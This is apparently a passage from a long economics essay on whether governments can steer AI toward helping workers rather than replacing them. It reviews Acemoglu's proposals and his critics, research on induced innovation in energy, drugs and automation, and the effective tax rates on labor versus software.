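Even if an official could pick out the tools that help workers, promoting them might delay the workers' replacement by only a few years. An AI model that can advise an expert on hard cases has much of the knowledge it would need to handle them alone, and the next model will have more. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from a human partner.

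Acemoglu and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to AI's unreliability. They say a tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while one that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong. A stethoscope helps a doctor make better diagnoses even though it can't make one itself. They conclude that the core work of teachers, health-care workers and craft workers is "ill-suited for full automation, at least at present."

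They wrote that in February 2026, and the evidence has changed quickly since. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects in which human judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the original paper scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at a high effort setting.

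A 41 percent success rate can be enough to displace people, even if it is too low for unsupervised work. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a 12-hour project. The client could instead pay $10 for an AI attempt and $50 for an expert to spend an hour checking it, and hire the freelancer only if the attempt fails. This saves money on average if the AI succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average cost is $645, so the client would hire the freelancer from the start. At 41.3 percent, the average cost is about $412, and the hours of skilled work per project fall by a third.

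Automation doesn't need near-perfect performance where an expert can spot a bad result quickly and easily. The pro-worker paper's claim that near-perfect performance is necessary holds better where failure is dangerous or takes years to show. It would be too dangerous, for example, to let an AI model attempt a bypass operation and call in a surgeon only if it went badly.

The index covers a kind of work that favors AI. Each project has a written brief and ends in a file that a judge can inspect. The projects involve no physical work and no continuing relationship with a client or a team, which leaves out most of what nurses, teachers and electricians do. A freelance designer's job also includes finding clients, working out what they want and responding when they change their minds, and the index doesn't measure how well an agent does any of that. It includes no trial in which an expert and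 an agent work together, so it can't show whether the expert still adds anything, and it has no data on wages.

In Huxiu's translation of his July essay, Acemoglu argues that AI's impressive results in coding and radiology come from laboratory settings where the context is clear. The *Remote Labor Index* partly answers this objection, because its projects come from the market. He also argues that combining people and AI makes more sense than having one imitate the other, because people learn from a few examples, from trial and error and from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. This is a reason to expect some lasting division of labor, but it leaves open how much of the work would be left for people and what it would pay.

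Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also defends the slower view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favors automation. They attribute the present emphasis partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science, and they propose different technical goals. One is an agent that shows its sources, assumptions and uncertainties as it works, so that a person can step in. Another is an agent fast enough to work with in real time. They compare today's slow agents to a colleague who leaves for 20 minutes whenever you ask him something, so it is easier to delegate to him than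 to talk with him.

Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with a thought experiment about programmers. Coding agents learned from public archives that record each step people take in writing software, and they produce code that a programmer can read and change. If those archives had never existed, companies might have trained agents to produce only the finished program, in a form no person could read. Unger and Narayanan think programmers would then have felt replaced. Law and medicine have no such archives, so what people choose to collect could influence whether AI in those fields works with experts or bypasses them.

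This is a good reason to think that designers have real choices, but those choices may not last. Companies already collect records of people at work to automate that work, and the same records would serve both purposes. A readable agent also lets an expert intervene but doesn't require it. Once the agent's work is good enough, an employer can save money by not paying anyone to read it.

Governments can still choose to keep people in jobs as AI becomes more capable, but the choice becomes more expensive. If an accountant with an AI assistant does a job for $100 and an AI model alone would do it equally well for $90, keeping the accountant costs society $10. If the model's price falls to $5, keeping the accountant costs $95. As long as the two together do better work than the model alone, a government can help workers by subsidizing tools that employers will want to keep. Once they no longer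 do, it would have to tax or forbid something that employers and customers both prefer. Governments do sometimes require a human, as they might for judges, but few voters would pay an extra $95 for each tax return.

A temporary choice can still be valuable. Ten more years of good pay would take many aircraft mechanics to retirement, though the same promise is much less attractive to someone just starting to train.

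### Who would do the steering?

Even if officials had the knowledge and the time, they might use their power to benefit someone other than the public. Decisions about which AI deserves public money would be worth billions to the companies that build it, and those companies can afford to lobby over them. New York's taxi regulations illustrate the risk. The city limited the number of cabs for decades, and much of the benefit went to permit owners, who rented their permits to drivers.

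*The Economist* made a version of this complaint in an August 2026 article that called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing." Smith quotes a line from the article in which an unnamed economist accuses Acemoglu of using his models to justify populist policies "that have been tried before and failed." The charge is hard to assess without knowing which policies the economist meant. It fits protecting an existing occupation from machines, an old idea with a poor record, better than it fits taxing labor and machines equally, which would be odd to call populist.

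Most of The Economist's article had little to do with whether a government can redirect AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, it revived disputes about the historical data behind his theory that good institutions make countries rich, and it criticized *Power and Progress* for linking the cotton gin to slavery. His forecasting record is more relevant. In 2024 he predicted that AI would add less than 0.53 percent to productivity over ten years. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, criticized the calculation, and Acemoglu has conceded that he overlooked AI agents. If the best-known advocate of redirecting AI missed something so important, a ministry would probably miss things too. But he mainly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and its direction matters more if it has a larger effect on work.

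Acemoglu called the article a hit piece, and *The Economist* then published his reply. According to *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (Yıldız, 2026), he turned the headline around, saying that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, it was the criticism that was unconvincing. Smith thinks many of the individual criticisms were justified but says they don't discredit Acemoglu, whom leading economists rushed to defend. A Project Syndicate article republished by Dhaka Courier argues that the real target was Acemoglu's influence on AI policy, and notes that the head of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on Meta's board. Even if the magazine had such a motive, its arguments could be right.

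The socialist magazine *Jacobin* defended Acemoglu against *The Economist* but criticized him for nearly the opposite reason. A caption in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) calls his proposals "all too vague." In *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), Jacobin's review of Acemoglu's new book, Gerard Di Trolio agrees that institutions matter but asks whose power they entrench and whether anyone can remake them. He cites the Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas, who saw the state as an expression of the balance of power between classes. On that view, where technology companies are strong and unions are weak, a government will not redirect AI to benefit workers, however good its proposed policies are.

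The February paper names particular budgets, tax rules and licensing laws, so the charge of vagueness is unfair to it. The charge is fairer to what Acemoglu has written since. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes his advice to "create corporate demand for pro-worker tools," which describes a result but leaves open who would make corporations want such tools. He does address power, and the August article in *Jacobin* itself reports his conclusion that society needs organizations able to push back, as it did in the nineteenth century. But a legislature would have to pass a law giving workers a voice before they had that voice, and he doesn't explain where the votes would come from.

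Critics on the right and the left both expect government to serve whoever is strongest, but they disagree about the remedy. *The Economist*, according to the account in Project Syndicate, favors measured regulation that leaves room for innovation, while *Jacobin* calls for workers to organize. Neither complaint shows that governments cannot influence AI's direction. A government that serves the strongest might influence it a great deal, in a direction its voters did not ask for. *Jacobin* cites China as the greatest challenge to Acemoglu's theory, because an authoritarian state is now advancing the technological frontier in several industries. This suggests that a state can promote technology well without giving the public much say in it.

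Gans largely accepts that some people would still have power over AI's direction if governments left it alone. In the October exchange with Acemoglu, he recalls a point from *Prediction Machines*, his earlier book with Agrawal and Goldfarb, that a person always chooses the objective an AI model learns to pursue. He grants that people in the AI labs are imposing their choices on everyone else, and that the rest of us may not notice their biases. So the two economists disagree more about who would choose AI's direction better than about whether anyone chooses it.

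Acemoglu's answer is democratic institutions. He lists four reasons people give for leaving AI to experts: politics is too polarized, voters don't understand the technology, competition will discipline the companies, and the companies' leaders are ethical enough to trust. He finds many of these unconvincing, and replies to the first that big decisions sometimes bring a society together. One of Acemoglu's remedies is to confine AI to safe domains. Gans objects that this would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organizations. He also prefers to manage AI's risks after they appear, but his reasons matter more for safety than for jobs. His objection to confining AI is strong for anyone worried about concentrated power, because large companies can wait for permission longer than many start-ups can. It is weaker against subsidies and public purchasing, which add experiments without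 forbidding any.

### Forecasting pay before a rollout

Gans and Acemoglu could settle part of their disagreement with a test. Before employers start using a new AI tool, economists would use the paper's five categories to predict whether it will raise or lower pay over the next three years, with separate predictions for people who already do the job and for newcomers. Some cities would get the tool before others, and researchers would compare wages between them. They would have to compare cities because a tool can lower pay through competition from outside the firm, as happened to taxi drivers. A study of one company, like the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, would miss that effect even if it had wage data.

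A test with 100 tools would usually be enough to tell moderate skill from luck, because coin tosses would get 60 or more right only about 3 percent of the time. If the economists did no better than chance, grants for particular pro-worker tools would be hard to defend, and the case for redirecting AI would have to rest on measures that don't require anyone to classify tools. If they got 75 right, Gans would have to explain why governments should ignore forecasts that good.

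A similar trial could test the argument about capability. Researchers would give the same projects to experts alone, to an AI model alone and to experts working with the model, repeating the trial with each new generation of models. If the experts' contribution shrank every time, even accurate forecasts of pay would soon go out of date. A government could still use a forecast that held for two years when renewing a software contract, but not when advising a 19-year-old about a trade that takes four years to learn.

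## Evidence that prices, taxes and public research change what gets invented

Officials' ability to recognize a helpful AI tool matters only if inventors respond to what governments do. Economists have tested whether they do mainly in energy, cars, drugs and factory machinery, where patents and drug approvals can be used to tell one kind of invention from another. The main difficulty is that inventions also affect prices and markets. For example, a good heart drug creates its own buyers, so finding more drugs for diseases with more customers is weak evidence that larger markets lead to more invention. The better studies use changes that inventors did not cause, such as an oil crisis, a baby boom or a labor reform in a foreign country.

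### Energy prices and car engines

American patents for solar energy rose from 10 in 1972, the year before the first oil crisis, to 218 in 1975. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern, using American patents from 1970 to 1994 in narrow fields such as solar power and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He measured each field's share of all patent applications by Americans. An equal rise in every kind of invention would leave that share unchanged, so his test captures the direction of technology rather than its pace.

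*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), a later summary of the work, reports that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5 percent more energy patents, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. At that rate, doubling energy prices would raise energy patents by only 28 percent.

The weakness of this test is that the whole country went through the same energy crisis while other things were changing too. For example, Popp has to adjust for increased federal spending on energy research. He also has to explain why patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He thinks the easy ideas ran out, and he tracks this by how often later patents cite earlier ones. His estimate depends heavily on that measure. When he replaces it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices seem to reduce energy research.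 He has a good explanation (ideas run out fastest when research is most intense), but anyone who distrusts patent citations also has reason to doubt his 3.5 percent estimate.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studies the car industry and has a better design, because it compares companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year. Fuel taxes vary a lot between countries, and a company that sells mostly where fuel is expensive has more reason to work on clean cars. The study uses patents from 80 countries for clean cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and for combustion engines.

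Hémous (2024), one of the researchers, explains in the lecture *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* how they built a separate fuel price for each company. They averaged fuel prices across 25 countries, weighted by where the company had patented before the study period, which they took as a sign of where it sold its cars. Because they fixed these weights in advance, a company could not change its own measured price by moving into a new market. They then followed each company over time and controlled for anything that affected all companies in a given year.

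When a company's fuel price rose by 10 percent, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents two years later and about 6 percent fewer for combustion engines. The drop came from engine patents that did not improve fuel efficiency. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they already had, a pattern called path dependence. The main weakness of this evidence is that where a company once patented is only a rough guide to where it sells. Countries with high fuel taxes may also have other policies that favor clean cars.

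Regulation can have similar effects. The European Union's carbon market covers only plants above a certain size, so the economists Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre could compare companies inside it with similar ones outside. Hémous reports that they found the market increased green innovation by 10 percent. He also cites Eugenie Dugoua's study of the 1987 Montreal agreement to phase out CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. After the agreement, patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased compared with those on similar chemicals.

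The design of a regulation also affects what inventors work on. Before 1990, most new coal power plants in America had to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulfur from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur, since nobody gained by exceeding 90 percent. A 1990 law capped total emissions and let plants trade permits. Inventors then filed fewer scrubber patents, but the new scrubbers removed more sulfur.

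Something similar could happen if a law required a person to approve every decision an AI model makes about a loan or a medical claim. Software companies would have a strong reason to make approval quick but hardly any reason to make the person's judgment more valuable.

### Drugs for the baby boomers

Governments that buy AI tools for hospitals and schools would be relying on the market-size effect, the tendency of inventors to work where there are more customers. The best-known test of this effect uses the baby boom. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the American market for drugs taken by young people shrank and the market for those taken by middle-aged people grew. Drug companies did not cause this shift, but they could predict it.

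In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn worked out how much of each kind of drug people of each age use. Holding those habits fixed, they calculated how population and income alone would have changed the market for each kind, and compared the result with the new drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved. A 1 percent larger potential market went with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with a new active ingredient, which are a better sign of real innovation, the increase was 4 to 6 percent.

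These effects are suspiciously large, because the theory predicts about 1 percent. Acemoglu and Linn suggest that this is because they measured potential rather than actual markets. In another set of data, a 1 percent rise in their measure went with about a 4 percent rise in actual sales, so innovation would respond roughly one for one to actual sales. Even that may be too high. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used newer data and methods and found that a 1 percent larger expected market led to only 0.23 percent more innovation. They estimate that it takes $2.5 billion of additional revenue to produce one new drug.

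If a government purchasing program made the market for software that supports nurses 20 percent larger, a one-for-one response would mean 20 percent more such products, while Dubois and colleagues' figure implies about 4 percent more.

Amy Finkelstein's study of vaccines, which Acemoglu and Linn describe, directly tests the effects of three American policies. The government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, had Medicare pay for flu shots, and set up funds to insure the makers of some vaccines against lawsuits. Companies then started significantly more clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases these policies targeted. Public purchasing of pro-worker AI would be harder to get right, because a hepatitis B vaccine is much easier to recognize than a pro-worker tool.

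Companies also have to believe that a policy will last. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that companies anticipate changes in their market 10 to 20 years ahead. They have more reason to trust a forecast of how many 60-year-olds there will be than a subsidy that the next Congress could cancel.

### Scarce workers and automation

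Research on wages and labor shortages is the most relevant to the dispute about AI because it deals with automation itself. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) start from the fact that factories rely on young and middle-aged people for manual work. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, so companies should want more robots. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, while Germany and South Korea, which were aging faster, had 17.1 and 19.7.

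A country's age structure might also depend on its technology, because young workers may move to wherever factories are hiring. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which robots presumably did not influence. In their main comparison, if the number of workers over 55 rose by 10 for every 100 younger ones, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, when the average increase was 3 per thousand. Aging alone explains about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

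Aging before 1990 does not predict which countries bought robots later, and aging has no effect on purchases of computers or non-automatic machine tools. Both findings make it less likely that aging countries were simply keener on technology in general. But the comparison covers only about 60 countries, and among the rich ones birth rates are a borderline weak predictor of aging, although a simpler version of the test gives similar results. Germany and South Korea also differ from the United States in many ways besides birth rates.

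Buying robots is also different from inventing them, but Acemoglu and Restrepo find that countries that age faster patent and export more automation technology. They find no similar pattern for other technologies. The strongest evidence on invention, however, comes from a study of individual companies.

In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) followed 3,236 companies that held more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011. To identify automation patents, they searched the text of European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories in which these terms were common, and counted every machinery patent in those categories as automation. This method can misclassify individual patents, but industries that used more of this technology did lose routine jobs.

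The researchers used a method similar to the one for cars. Makers of machinery sell to factories in many countries, so the wages that matter to them are the ones their customers pay. For each company, the researchers averaged wages across 41 countries, weighting them by where the company had previously patented. They compared companies from the same country in the same year, so a boom at home could not account for the result. When customers' wages for low-skilled workers rose by 1 percent, companies filed between 2 and 5 percent more automation patents two years later. The number of other machinery patents they filed did not change.

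Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, because factories need skilled people to run automated machinery. A law that raised everyone's wages by the same percentage would therefore have had little net effect. Labor costs influence automation patents mainly through the wage gap between the workers a machine replaces and the workers needed to run it.

Wages can rise for many reasons, so Hémous and colleagues also looked at policies. Higher minimum wages were associated with more automation patents. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms pushed more people to look for work and held down pay, especially for the low-skilled. Foreign companies that depended more on German customers then produced fewer automation inventions than other foreign companies. This is good evidence that a government can change what gets invented, even in other countries and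 without intending to.

*Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, by Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, examines how an influx of workers affects automation patents. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to West Germany after the Soviet Union collapsed, and many were willing to take manual jobs (Danzer et al. 2024, the published version). Starting in 1996 and 1997, most West German states decided where the immigrants would live, so they could not settle wherever jobs were plentiful. The researchers compared patents across regions before and after the immigrants arrived. For each additional worker per thousand manual and unskilled workers, a region produced 0.05 fewer automation patents. The effect was strongest after two years and was largest among big manufacturers. Some automation research may have just moved from one region to another, so this comparison cannot show how much it fell in Germany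 as a whole.

### Wartime laboratories and the space race

A government can also pay for research directly, and the largest example comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development gave companies and universities more than 2,000 contracts for work on radar, penicillin and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared local clusters of inventors that received a lot of this money with clusters that received less. After the war, the better-funded clusters pulled ahead in patents, and new high-tech companies and jobs followed. The lead lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the fields the office had funded.

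This is the best evidence for Mazzucato's view that a public program can redirect technology for decades. It also suggests stronger path dependence than Acemoglu estimated for automation. But the office looked for the most capable contractors, who might have outperformed others anyway, and electronics would have become a major field even without the war. The Pentagon also kept spending heavily on many of the same fields during the Cold War, so it is hard to tell how temporary the push was.

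*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies' own research spending rose by 5 to 6 percent. This contradicts critics who say that public research displaces private research. Productivity also rose, but only modestly. The paper used data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. Governments might fund industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is, so the paper used changes in military research budgets, which depend largely on wars and threats. However, companies that receive research money from a defense ministry may also expect weapons orders, and they may be spending their own money to win those orders.

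The space race is more discouraging for advocates of missions, although Apollo, their favorite example, did put people on the Moon. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified American intelligence on the Soviet space program to identify the technologies in which the United States felt it had to compete. Places that already specialized in those technologies got a windfall when the race began, for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Manufacturing in space-related industries grew there, and so did employment, but the growth was about what other kinds of government spending produce.

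Manufacturing output is an incomplete measure because it misses benefits such as better weather satellites. The finding still weakens the claim that an ambitious technical mission will pay for itself through spillovers. A government that wants AI to improve cancer care should expect that result and judge the program by it.

### From engines and drugs to language models

Together, these studies leave little doubt that money influences the direction of invention. It is less clear how well they predict what would happen in AI.

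Robots replace factory workers, so higher pay for engineers discouraged automation. Language models, however, write code and draft contracts, so higher pay for programmers and lawyers may encourage AI companies to automate their work. That would fit the theory, but the machinery patents end in 2011 and cannot test it. According to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release about the machinery study, the researchers want more work on this question.

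AI is also a much more general technology. An electric motor is useless in a car that runs only on gasoline, so a carmaker has to choose which engine to improve. An AI company can put off that choice, because the tool that helps a call-center agent and the tool that replaces her can run on the same model. A change in wages or taxes might therefore alter the products that companies build on a model without altering the model.

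Another difference is the number of companies. Estimates like those for machinery are averages over thousands of firms, so they are a poor guide to a handful of frontier labs whose leaders have strong views about what they are building. A lab determined to build AGI will probably not change course because demand for nursing software is somewhat higher. The many companies that build products on the labs' models are more like the makers of machinery. A start-up choosing between hospitals and call centers needs to know which will pay, and public purchasing could well determine its choice.

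The supply of people who can do the research is also limited. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) studies how inventors of clean electricity respond to natural gas prices, using the American shale boom, which made gas cheaper in North America than elsewhere. Most of the response came from people who already worked on clean energy. AI researchers can probably change subject more easily, since much of their knowledge applies to both pro-worker AI and other kinds. But if few want to switch, a subsidy for pro-worker AI would mostly raise the pay of those who already work on it.

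The American government spends about $3 billion a year on AI research, far less than AI companies do. Moretti and colleagues' result cannot simply be applied to fields like AI, because it comes partly from industries such as aerospace, where the government pays for a large part of the research and buys much of the product. Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research. If the government raised its own spending by 10 percent, or $300 million, the estimate would predict at least $5 billion of additional private research, or about $17 for every public dollar, which is not believable.

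Three billion dollars could still matter in places where companies spend little. It would pay for many trials of how nurses and teachers work with AI, or for benchmarks that score models on whether they improve a person's decisions. Wartime research is a poor precedent for anything larger, because the government was then the main customer for radar and could direct the people who knew how to build it.

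Delay is a further problem. Five years was quick for energy research, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A subsidy for tools that help accountants might not have its full effect until after employers have stopped needing accountants. AI companies may respond faster than energy companies did, since new software doesn't require a new factory, but evidence from older industries can't show whether they will.

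None of the studies above measures the direction of AI invention. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) applies ideas about policy and innovation to AI, but it examines how capable an AI model a developer builds when the supply of clean electricity changes, not whether the model helps workers or replaces them. The analysis is theoretical, with a calibrated example. In it, energy costs restrain the developer only if the energy needed for a better AI model grows faster than the model's market value.

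Economists have some of the tools needed to measure the direction of AI development. Hémous and colleagues point to work by Autor and three coauthors that links patents to particular occupations and separates inventions that automate an occupation's work from those that add to it. The same invention can do both, for different occupations. Applied to AI, the method would miss whatever companies keep secret instead of patenting and what employers do with a tool after they buy it. Product descriptions and job advertisements might fill some of the gap. To learn whether policy changes the direction, researchers would also need a change in labor costs or public purchasing, comparable to the Hartz reforms, that affected some AI developers much more than others.

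## Whether taxes favor machines over workers, and proposals to tax AI

The tax argument is the easiest part of the case for redirecting AI to quantify. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose nine policies, including equal taxes on labor and machines. Other economists and several members of Congress want to go further and tax AI itself.

### What an effective tax rate measures

An effective tax rate is the rate at which a use of labor or capital is taxed after deductions and credits. For a worker, it is the gap between what the employer pays and what the worker gets, as a share of what the employer pays. For a machine, it is the gap between the return the machine has to earn and the return its investors keep, as a share of that required return.

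Suppose a company can fill a position with a worker or with software, and either would cost $60,000 a year without taxes. The worker will not take the job for less than $60,000 in take-home pay. The software sells for $200,000 and loses a quarter of its value each year, or $50,000, and the investors who finance it want a 5 percent return, or $10,000.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate effective tax rates of 25.5 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. At those rates, a worker who takes home $60,000 costs the company about $80,500 ($60,000 divided by 0.745). Software that loses $50,000 in value and earns investors $10,000 after tax costs about $60,500, because the 5 percent rate applies only to the investors' return.

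The company would therefore choose the software even if it were much worse value. If the software cost $75,000 a year before tax, the company would still save almost $5,000 by buying it, while society would use up $75,000 of resources to free labor worth $60,000. The loss falls on the government, which gives up $20,500 in taxes on the worker and collects about $700 on the software.

The labor rate consists mainly of payroll taxes of 15.3 percent and an average income tax of about 10 percent. It also includes a small amount for benefits, such as health insurance, that workers value at less than they cost. Adding the welfare payments that people lose when they find work raises the rate to 33.5 percent. But the calculation treats the whole payroll tax as a loss to workers, although paying it earns them Social Security and Medicare, so the true disincentive is probably somewhat smaller.

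The rate on machines is low mostly because of write-offs. A company can deduct the price of equipment from its taxable profit, but how much that deduction is worth depends on how soon it can take it. Ignoring the investors' own taxes, the yearly cost of the software is

$$P\,(r+\delta)\,\frac{1-\alpha\,\tau_c}{1-\tau_c}$$

where P is its price, r the return that investors want, δ the share of its value it loses each year, and τ_c the corporate tax rate. The number α is what the deductions are worth today, as a share of the price. If the company can deduct everything at once, α is 1, the fraction equals 1, and the corporate tax drops out. In effect the government pays 21 percent of the purchase and takes 21 percent of what the software earns, so the return on the company's own money stays the same. If the company also borrows to buy the software and deducts the interest, the effective rate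 can even be negative.

If instead the company had to spread the deductions evenly over five years, α would be about 0.91 at 5 percent interest. The effective corporate tax on the software would then be about 13 percent instead of zero, but this would raise the software's yearly cost by only about $1,400. Nearly all of the $20,000 gap between the worker and the software comes from taxing the worker heavily.

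### The best rates, and what they depend on

The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about half of the decline up to the mid-2010s to more generous write-offs. They calculate that, for the same revenue, households would be best off with tax rates of 18.22 percent on labor and 26.65 percent on capital. Compared with the tax system of the 2010s, those rates would increase employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. The welfare gain would be worth only 0.38 percent of consumption, which is similar to Acemoglu's small estimate of the loss from inventing too many robots.

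These numbers follow from a standard rule that governments should tax most lightly whatever shrinks most in response to a tax. The three economists assume that labor and capital respond about equally. People work 0.7 percent more when they keep 1 percent more of their earnings, and investors supply 0.65 percent more capital when they keep 1 percent more of their returns. Labor should be taxed less than capital in their analysis because they also assume the 15 percent wage premium that Acemoglu used in his estimate for robots, which here means that employers hire too few people even without taxes.

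Zwick (2020), in his *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, says that most economists believe capital is more responsive than labor. He cites estimates of between 6 and 14 for the response of capital, which the paper puts at 0.65. If the true value were near those estimates, the best tax on capital would be much lower. He also objects that the model includes a flaw in the labor market but none in the capital market, although many firms with good projects have trouble raising money. When Acemoglu and colleagues add an equal flaw to the capital market, the gains fall by about half. They also find that the tax system would still be biased against labor if the response of capital were 1, though this is far below the estimates Zwick cites.

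Their model also assumes that capital loses 5.5 percent of its value a year, while software, by their own figures, loses 23.4 percent. This matters for AI because a higher tax on capital raises the cost of using software less. At a 5 percent return, raising the tax from 10 to 26.65 percent would make the capital in their model about 11 percent more expensive to use, but software only 4 percent more expensive. Most of the change in the cost of software relative to labor would therefore come from a cut in labor taxes.

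If Congress cannot set the best tax rates on labor and capital, the paper recommends an automation tax, an extra tax on capital only where it takes over tasks that people do relatively well. With a tax of 10.15 percent, companies would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent and output would hardly change, because the tax would stop only automation that saves little. The extra tax would serve no purpose if the ordinary taxes on labor and capital were set correctly.

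Congress has since moved the other way. The 2017 law let companies write off the full cost of equipment and software in the first year, but that provision had begun to expire. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 law restored the full write-off and made it permanent. The center, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson lead, still gives 5 percent as today's tax rate on software and equipment. That figure is the 2020 paper's estimate rather than a new calculation, but it is a reasonable guess because the same write-off applies.

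An employer that subscribes to an AI service gets little direct benefit from this law, because it could always deduct the fee as an ordinary expense. The law mainly benefits companies that buy chips and servers. It may lower what employers pay for AI if those companies pass on the savings.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that federal tax breaks saved Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia $75 billion in 2025. It also reports that Amazon paid 1.4 percent of its profits in federal income tax and Alphabet 7.9 percent, against a legal rate of 21 percent. These percentages are also called effective tax rates, but here the term means the tax a company paid in one year as a share of all its profits. Part of the gap between these percentages and the legal rate is tax that write-offs have only postponed, although a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing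 it.

### Tax breaks that created jobs

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found that American factories that got the largest tax breaks for equipment gained jobs compared with others. If cheaper machines had led companies to replace workers, those factories should have lost jobs by comparison. The researchers used confidential census data on manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011, a period in which Congress introduced faster write-offs for equipment. They compared the third of plants that benefited most, which would otherwise have waited longest for their deductions, with the rest.

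By 2011, the favored plants had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more workers than if they had followed the same path as the other plants. The increase was 11.5 percent for factory-floor jobs and 8.1 percent for other jobs. The plants did not become more productive, and average earnings fell by 2.7 percent because the new workers were younger and less educated. The two groups of plants had followed similar trends before the tax change, which makes it more likely that the tax break caused the differences.

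Curtis and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects. Cheaper equipment gives a plant a reason to replace people with machines, but it also lowers the plant's costs, so the plant can sell more and needs more workers and other inputs. They estimate that this growth in scale accounts for 90 percent of the increase in factory-floor jobs. They also find that machines and production workers were complements, meaning plants with more machines needed more people to run them.

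This conflicts less with the 2020 paper than it seems to, because the model of Acemoglu and colleagues also predicts that tax cuts for capital create jobs. They object to the cost, calculating that the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1 percent at $162,851 per job to the government, while a cut in labor taxes with the same total cost would have created jobs for $45,954 each. Curtis and colleagues do not test that comparison, but they do contradict the 2020 paper's explanation for the high cost per job, that the tax cuts encouraged automation.

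Both could still be partly right. Most equipment a factory buys, such as a bigger oven or a faster press, improves work that machines already do rather than automating new tasks. A tax break for all equipment could therefore add jobs on average while subsidizing some machines that replace people. Comparing plants also cannot show the effect on jobs nationwide, because a favored plant may grow by taking customers from others.

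Other evidence is mixed. In their slides *Integrators*, Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) summarize recent studies in which firms that invest hire more workers without changing their mix of skills. They hypothesize that these firms often do not hire workers with the skills most needed to use new machines. But Zwick describes a study by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang in which firms that bought more equipment because of tax breaks employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

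For AI, the outcome depends on which of the two effects is larger. If wages stay the same, a standard approximation is

$$\text{change in jobs} \approx s\,(\eta-\sigma)\times \text{fall in the cost of AI}$$

with both changes in percent. Here s is AI's share of the company's costs, η (eta, with a different meaning from before) is how much sales grow, in percent, when the price falls by 1 percent, and σ measures how easily AI replaces the workers in question. Suppose AI is a tenth of costs, a tax break makes it 20 percent cheaper, and η is 2. Curtis and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.73 between factory machines and workers who are not on the production line, such as managers and office staff. At that value, employment would rise by 2.5 percent. If AI replaced such workers much more easily, with a σ of 4, employment would fall by 4 percent.

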